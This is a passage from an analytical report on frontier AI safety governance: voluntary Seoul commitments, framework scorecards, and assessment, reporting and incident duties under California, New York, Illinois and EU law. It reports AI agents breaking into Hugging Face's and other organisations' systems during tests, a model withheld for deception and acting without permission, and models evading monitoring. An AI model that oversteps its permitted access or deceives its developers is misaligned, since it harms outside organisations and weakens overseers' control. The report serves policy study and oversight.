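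The timing departs from the offshore model and from most AI rules, which concentrate on release. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, so an assessment on launch day would have come too late. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, among other measures, review training data by hand, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and run monitoring that could automatically pause a training run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

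OpenAI also proposes recording dissent and requiring senior approval, which Zvi reports would come from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks the proposals would put the industry far ahead of its current practice if companies fully carried them out, but he doesn't think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count a model's failed attempt at something forbidden as an incident, because the attempt shows what the model intended.

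His doubt points to the difference between a list of good practices and a safety case. In a safety case, an offshore operator has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough with all its valves and alarms in place, not just list them. OpenAI's guidelines specify which protections a developer should have, but not yet how to determine from them how much risk is left.

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, and that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its foundation, whereas an offshore operator has to convince an outside regulator, the Health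 and Safety Executive.

OpenAI's suggestion for setting capability thresholds has the same difficulty. The company favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity results, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

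## How well have developers kept their voluntary promises to assess their models?

Outsiders can check whether a company published a document it promised to publish. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published frameworks, ten of the sixteen had one by December 2025. One of the ten, xAI, finished its framework in August 2025, six months late.

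Among the other six, IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had published no framework. Four more companies signed after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not, bringing the total to twelve frameworks from twenty signatories. Mistral and Zhipu are both well-known developers, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed their frameworks as unpublished in July 2026.

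The promise probably still did some good, since nine of the twelve frameworks came after Seoul. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one before then. An earlier promise had a worse start. Four major developers agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given that access by late April 2024.

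Besides promising to publish a framework, the companies made a harder promise at Seoul, which was not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the company's threshold. When the two host governments announced this pledge in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, published by the UK government, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but added that regulation would have to accompany it. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks shows that six companies wrote the full pledge into their own rules, with conditions for halting both development and release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development, Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development but not release, and Cohere had neither.

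Companies have also been slow to put their frameworks into practice. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The institute based these ratings partly on the companies' own survey answers.

### Scores for promises and scores for conduct

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. A framework earned 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 25% if it covered the practice partially and 100% if it was exemplary. "We may consider" scored lower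 than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the researchers call their standard aspirational, and AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest for governance, where companies could borrow most easily from other industries.

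Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would accept, and all of them scored below 25%. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The text of the Seoul pledge, which AGORA reproduces, states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If a company never defines "severe", nobody can establish whether it kept its promise.

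The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade what companies do, whereas SaferAI scored only what they had written down. For its July 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and gave it to seven outside experts, who awarded grades from A+ to F in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas. One area, risk assessment, is close to the subject of this section because it covers testing that companies have carried out rather than testing they say they will do. Its six indicators include dangerous-capability tests, human uplift trials, outside testing before release and independent review of the company's own evaluations.

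| Company | Seoul promise | SaferAI score for framework (2025) | Risk assessment grade (2026) | Overall grade (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, published | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed, published | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, published | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | Signed, published | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Signed, published | 16% | D- | F |
| Z.ai | Signed, not published | None | F | D- |
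| Mistral | Signed, not published | None | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F | F |

Companies that published frameworks also test more, but the promise may not be why. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined earlier promises that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in the first round generally did better than those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than fifteen months to comply before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, voluntary promises partly reflect what careful companies were already doing, and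 have the least effect on the companies that people are most worried about.

Scores like these have serious limits. SaferAI checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well with a clear threshold set far too high. A company with strong internal practices but a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

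Rankings depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI scored Meta a point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also counts research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute has more evidence but depends heavily on what companies disclose. It concedes that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little or just publishes little. None of the three companies with failing overall grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, answered its survey, so their grades partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Small changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but the institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer, and it doesn't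 publish the reviewers' individual grades.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a better check than a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework, since Meta had also published model weights when it signed at Seoul and still wrote one.

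### Late and missing model reports

The Seoul signatories also promised to report their models' capabilities and limits publicly, and three model releases in 2025 tested that promise.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but did not publish a model report until some weeks later. It said the first release was experimental and the report would come when the model became generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

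The third case was xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Stelling and colleagues note that it came without a model report, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied to critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until its report in August. That month it also finished its framework, leaving out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the removed thresholds.

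Google and OpenAI each based their defense on a term they had defined themselves. An "experimental" model can still have many users, and while the report was missing, they were exposed to whatever risks it was supposed to describe. OpenAI's defense is more persuasive, because a model weaker than its predecessors adds little new danger, but readers need some test results to know that it is weaker in the ways that matter. Neither company clearly broke its promises, because neither had promised a report for every model by a fixed date. xAI has the worst record of the three, because it promised to share results and then dropped the numbers that outsiders could have used to judge them.

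### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also change its promise. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version instead makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

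Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also thought that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company to put in place alone.

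Suppose two developers are each about to train a model they cannot make safe, and each model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe (the numbers are invented). The combined risk is about 4%. If one developer pauses and the other carries on as before, the risk falls to 2%. The pause would do net harm only if it raised the rival's risk by more than two percentage points, perhaps by giving the rival enough customers and money to train something more dangerous. That could happen, but it is a prediction about how competitors and governments would react, which is much harder to check than whether a safeguard is ready. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause by a leading company would persuade others to join it.

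The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the changes at several companies as moving the goalposts and argued that this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its change, which it contrasts with the public warnings of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, complained that companies had once promised to release systems only with adequate safety measures but were now planning to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

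The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. These four companies are among only six that had written the full Seoul pledge into their frameworks by the end of 2025. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. The text, as reproduced by AGORA, allows a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic did explain its change, so critics could respond to its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some earlier changes to their frameworks without clear justification, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat. The pledge to stop "in the extreme" is also one of the approaches that may change. Only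 three broad outcomes are fixed: companies are to manage risks effectively, be accountable and be appropriately transparent. A critic would therefore have to show that a company that will stop only when it is well ahead no longer manages its risks effectively, which is harder than showing that it broke a pledge.

The developers' newer promises on this subject require less of each company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these statements are conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to act first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end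 it or who would decide.

The frameworks improved in other respects over the same period. The institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This makes commercial sense, because a company loses little by describing its tests at greater length but could one day lose the lead by keeping a pledge to stop.

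### When companies held back

A weaker written promise does not always mean weaker conduct. OpenAI paused work and cancelled a release in the summer and autumn of 2026. Comparing those decisions with its framework shows how much the framework influenced them.

The August pause is a fairly good example of a company keeping its word. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in December 2025 requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, regardless of release plans. OpenAI paused some of its Astra work when the models only might have reached that level, although it could have used the uncertainty as an excuse to continue.

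The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra had less to do with the framework, which tracked three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The reported reasons for the cancellation, deception and acting without permission, were not among them. OpenAI deserves credit for showing restraint that the framework did not call for, but if it had released the model, critics would have struggled to identify a broken promise.

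Anthropic also limited the release of its Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in operating systems and browsers. It judged the model too consequential for an unrestricted release and gave the public a version with stronger safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic made this decision after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that the company still weighs danger without the pledge. But the decision was easier than a pause, since Anthropic could keep training and still sell a restricted product.

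The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 index on 3 June, so the index did not cover OpenAI's restraint or the worst failure of the year, which happened in July.

### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. OpenAI took four more days to work out that its own test had probably caused the attack. It published a technical report in August, and official investigations followed.

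Only OpenAI could reasonably have answered for what went wrong in the test, because it had built the model, chosen to test its hacking ability and run the test. It responded more fully than is usual in the industry, publishing a technical report and proposing stricter rules on training. But it fell short in noticing that the assessment had gone wrong, which a promise to assess models presumably includes.

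Responsibility is harder to assign when someone other than the developer runs the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real organisations' systems during testing. Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire as a contractor, ran some of these tests. A developer could argue that it hired a specialist because the specialist knows how to run dangerous tests safely. The contractor sets up the test and can most easily see that something in it connects to the outside world. By the cost argument from accident law, the contractor would then have the duty to prevent that particular mistake.

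The developer controls most of the rest. It decides which model to hand over and whether to leave its safety training in place, writes the contract, and can refuse to supply a model until it has checked the arrangements. It also benefits from the test, because it needs the results to sell the model. Common-law courts face a similar question when a client hires an independent contractor. They usually do not hold the client liable for the contractor's carelessness, but they make an exception for inherently dangerous work, since otherwise a client could escape responsibility by paying someone else to do it. Having a capable model practise attacks could reasonably fall under that exception.

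The most workable arrangement is to hold the developer accountable to outsiders and the contractor accountable to the developer. An organisation that finds an AI agent in its systems can't be expected to know which testing company was involved or what its contract said. The developers made the promises at Seoul, and Irregular did not sign them. A developer that has to pay for a contractor's mistake can recover the money under the contract, and it has a reason to choose contractors carefully.

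Under this arrangement, a developer would want to inspect and approve its contractors' methods to prevent accidents, which would make the testers less independent. The developer could limit this problem by checking only that the test is safely contained and leaving the questions and scoring to the tester. Contractors that serve several developers may also repeat the same mistake for each client, and a developer that sees only its own tests would not notice the pattern.

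Before these incidents, the companies had promised very different things about disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's evidence, collected by early June, gives the position of each:

| Company | What it had said it would do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assemble an incident team under a named commander and report to authorities by the legal deadlines |
| Google DeepMind | "Aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
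| Meta | Update the model's published report after a major incident |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any external body |

All four companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. In principle, that agreement could help one company learn from another's testing accident. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which companies had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered.

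These arrangements concern authorities, the public and other developers. As the institute describes them, none includes a promise to tell the organisation whose systems a model has entered, even though that organisation most needs to know and can do the most to limit the damage.

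## What must developers assess, publish and report under the laws already passed?

Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow the California law closely and take effect in stages from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies, and its Code of Practice sets out in much more detail how they should assess their models.

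### How a company's own rules become binding

The three state laws share a mechanism. A large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. It must not then make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics that the framework must cover:

- use of national, international and industry standards
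- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- safeguards
- review of the assessments before release or extensive internal use
- use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- protection of unreleased model weights
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it decides what to promise. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the provision on outside assessors a "self-described policy commitment". A company could arguably cover that topic by writing that it seldom uses outside assessors.

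The ban on false statements extends beyond the framework to anything a frontier developer claims about the catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, so a misleading interview could break the law. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The second condition matters because people who assess their own company's model can be sincere and still be wrong.

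California's legislature explained in the bill that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that it found not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Binding companies to their own frameworks also spares legislators from writing technical standards that might be out of date within a year. A company also has little basis for objecting that a rule is impossible to follow if it wrote the rule itself.

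### Which risks count

The state laws cover only catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

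The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model helped with a thousand frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The human oversight condition excludes more. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company is supervising the model, so the attack probably falls outside the definition no matter how much damage it does.

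The definition also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This settles part of the dispute over what to compare a model with. A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's model that would have given the same help.

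The EU's list of risks is broader than the state laws'. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026) of METR, compares the two regimes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The state laws don't mention manipulation, and the EU's cyber category, unlike theirs, doesn't require the model to act alone.

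### Should duties attach to the company or the model?

Under the state laws, a company's duties depend on both its models and its size. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework and publish risk assessments. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law names only large developers.

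The EU has no revenue test, and its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to Kodama and Chen, a company above that threshold has to meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, gives it a waiver. Three invented developers show how much the choice of test matters:

| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Largest training run (operations) | Duties under the state laws | Duties if it offers the model in the EU |
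|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with efficient training methods | $3 billion | 5 × 10^25 | None | Full |
| Start-up with large investors but no sales | $0 | 2 × 10^26 | Basic | Full |
| Established company with a very large model | $3 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Full | Full |

The first company escapes the state laws because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. In July 2025, before governors had signed any of these laws, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that such thresholds could miss smaller models that reach concerning capabilities through more efficient training. When California's law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in another analysis that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections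 of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, but the computing power needed for any given capability is falling, so some dangerous models may still stay below it.

Dean Ball, whose proposals for private oversight came up earlier, argued with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 Carnegie paper that frontier regulation should attach to companies instead. They suggested a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. The argument can be set out as follows:

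1. Much of the danger comes from how a company works, including how it protects its models' weights, uses its models internally and responds to warnings from staff.
2. These practices affect all of the company's models, including those below any computing threshold.
3. A rule that applies only to particular models will miss some of this danger, and companies can avoid it by changing how they train.
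4. Therefore the rules should apply to the company.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the first premise, since the quality of OpenAI's containment and monitoring mattered as much as the model's capability.

A defender of model-based rules can reply that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its products. A large company may spend billions on models that recommend films, while a small one trains a model that can design pathogens. Revenue is an especially poor measure of research activity. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company, but spending is harder to verify than revenue because companies can classify their costs in different ways.

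New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

Each side seems right about different duties. An assessment covers a particular model, so the duty to publish one should depend on what the model can do. Security, incident reporting and honesty concern the whole company. The weakest part of the state laws is that a developer must meet both tests before the most important duties apply. Requiring both does protect small companies from heavy paperwork, which was one of the legislature's aims. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether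 to update the definitions used in the tests, though only the legislature can change them.

### What a developer must publish about each model

California requires developers to produce a model report, which it calls a transparency report, by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must state the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. New York and Illinois have the same requirements, and Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

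Under this deadline, xAI's 2025 delay in publishing Grok 4's test results would now break California law if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Google's defence that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" would also be weaker, because the law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it. The law makes an exception when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but a company would struggle to apply it to a product that anyone could open in a browser.

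Developers also have to report on a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and the law leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial. In early 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google said evaluations of an earlier model still applied and further tests had confirmed the launch was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days without a report of its own, and outsiders couldn't check Google's safety results that week, even if they were good.

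### Models that the public never uses

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. California therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to any different schedule.

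These summaries are confidential, and the laws exempt them from public-records requests. There are good reasons for this, since a description of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone else do the same. But it means that only a handful of officials outside the developer can read the summaries.

The phrase "any assessment" also gives companies an incentive to promise few assessments. The framework must explain how the company assesses internal risks, and the company must follow it. But the law sets no minimum number of assessments, so a company that promises few will have few to summarise. OpenAI's September proposal to require a safety case before training runs continue would produce far more evidence, but California could enforce it only after OpenAI wrote it into its legally binding framework.

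New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts for officials. It doesn't include a safety assessment, and filing it registers the developer without granting approval.

### How quickly incidents must reach the authorities

Before these laws, the companies' promises on incidents ranged from a detailed reporting plan to no written requirement. All three states now count four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates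 materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the law does not define "discover", so a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation ended. The New York State Assembly (2026) bill that amended the RAISE Act addresses this problem by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses the same reasonable-belief test. In all three states, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious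 injury.

Only the fourth category could apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because no one has reported deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion. It is debatable whether OpenAI's test, which was designed to elicit hacking, also covers deception aimed at OpenAI, and whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense or merely went unnoticed. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. Under New York's rule, which was not yet in force, the deadline would have been 23 July at the latest, and possibly earlier if OpenAI had grounds for suspicion before 20 July.

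The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm. Developers who have signed the Code have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would appear to count as a serious cybersecurity breach without any argument about deception, provided the EU rules covered the model. Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must analyse the root cause, whereas California's initial report needs only a "short and plain statement".

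This table compares the main duties of a large developer as of November 2026. An asterisk marks a duty not yet in effect.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027* | January 2027*; framework and audit, January 2028* | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same* | Same* | 10^25 operations |
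| Revenue threshold | More than $500 million | Same* | Same* | None |
| Framework | Publish and follow; describe ten topics | Same, but "in detail"* | Same as California* | Give to the AI Office; must meet set criteria |
| Danger thresholds | Company defines them | Company defines them* | Company defines them* | Company defines measurable tiers for specified risks |
| Model report | Public, by release | Public, by release* | Public, by release; summaries machine-readable* | To the AI Office, normally by release |
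| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise* | Every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise* | Part of assessment throughout the model's life |
| Incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent* | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent* | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

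The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 2028 date only to the framework and to an annual outside audit, which neither of the other states requires. It sets no separate date for model reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports, so these requirements appear to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. For a year, a large developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires the framework.

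### What the EU Code adds

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article is general, so the Code of Practice sets out how a company can comply.

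A company that signs the Code agrees to take a series of steps for each specified risk. It gathers information about the risk, evaluates the model, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It then compares the result with measurable risk tiers that it defined in advance. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also allocate responsibility for these risks across the organisation.

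Under the Code, testers must also have appropriate access and resources. Kodama and Chen list what these include, such as versions of the model with minimal safety training, earlier test results, enough staff and computing power, and a recommended 20 business days or more of access before release. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The state laws have no equivalent requirements, so a company in California could test its model for one afternoon if its framework allowed this and it described the test honestly.

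The EU and California also differ in who sees the assessment. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories supply their frameworks to the AI Office, and the Code also requires them to send it a report on each model. The AI Office can therefore see details that a company would not put on its website, but the public may get only a summary. In California, the public gets a report, but no official routinely receives the full assessment behind it.

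Signing the Code is optional, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets its obligations. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may face more requests for information and access.

The EU's Code specifies which risks to assess and requires measurable risk tiers, but each company proposes its own thresholds for those tiers. The main difference from California is that a European official can ask a company why it chose a particular number, while a company in California may not have to choose one.

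### One model released in California and the EU

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model called Larch using 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer has signed the EU Code and plans to release Larch in both places on the same day.

*Before and during training.* California requires the company to have a published framework, but not to notify anyone that it is training a model. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that Larch will reach 10^25 operations. Larch would reach that threshold about 3% of the way through training, and the company would know this in advance. The company must also run lighter evaluations at suitable points during development. If its engineers start using Larch to write code and the company assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, it must send a summary of that assessment to California's Office of Emergency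 Services, normally within the quarter.

*Testing.* The company runs a trial to measure how much Larch helps novices plan a biological weapon. Novices who use Larch complete 35% of the steps correctly, compared with 20% for novices with only the internet. In its California framework, the company promises extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant" help, but it doesn't define "significant". Its managers decide that a gain of 15 percentage points is not significant. California would find it hard to challenge that decision if they made it reasonably and in good faith.

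For the EU, the company must already have defined a measurable tier. If it had set the tier at 10 points, Larch would have reached it, and the company would have to show that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. At 20 points, Larch would have stayed below the tier. The Code doesn't prevent a lenient choice, but the company would have to justify it to the AI Office and could not easily move the tier after seeing the result. It would also need outside evaluators with enough time to work, so finishing training on Monday and releasing the model on Friday would depart from the Code's recommendations.

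On release day in California, the company publishes a system card that summarises the trial and its conclusion. No official has to read the card or approve the release first. In the EU, the company submits its model report to the AI Office, including its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The AI Office doesn't approve the release in advance either, but it can demand more information afterwards.

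*A change to the safeguards.* Two months later, the company loosens the classifier that blocks biology questions, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The classifier is a separate program, so Larch has not changed. Whether California requires a new report depends on how the company's framework defines a substantial modification. The Code requires an updated report if the change materially weakens the company's grounds for considering the risk acceptable. The Code's test is better, because the original conclusion may have depended on the classifier.

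*An incident.* A criminal then directs Larch to attack a hospital's computers. Emergency care stops for a day and a patient dies. In the EU, the company would have two days to report the disruption and ten days to report the death. In California, it would probably not have to report either event, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, a human directed the attack, and the company did not lose control of its model. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference, because New York defines incidents the same way.

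### Does the law reward vague words?

The decision about "significant" help points to the main objection to the state laws. Compare two sentences that a company might put in its framework:

- "We will not release a model that scores above 0.80 on our virology test until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards."
- "We will apply safeguards that we consider appropriate to a model's risk."

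Suppose a new model scores 0.81, the outside team needs another month, and a rival is about to release a competing product. A company that wrote the first sentence must wait, change its framework or break the law, while one that wrote the second can release the model. Before SB 53, a company that broke the first promise would have faced some embarrassment. The law adds the risk of a penalty for breaking it, but almost no risk for a company that wrote the second sentence, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the second.

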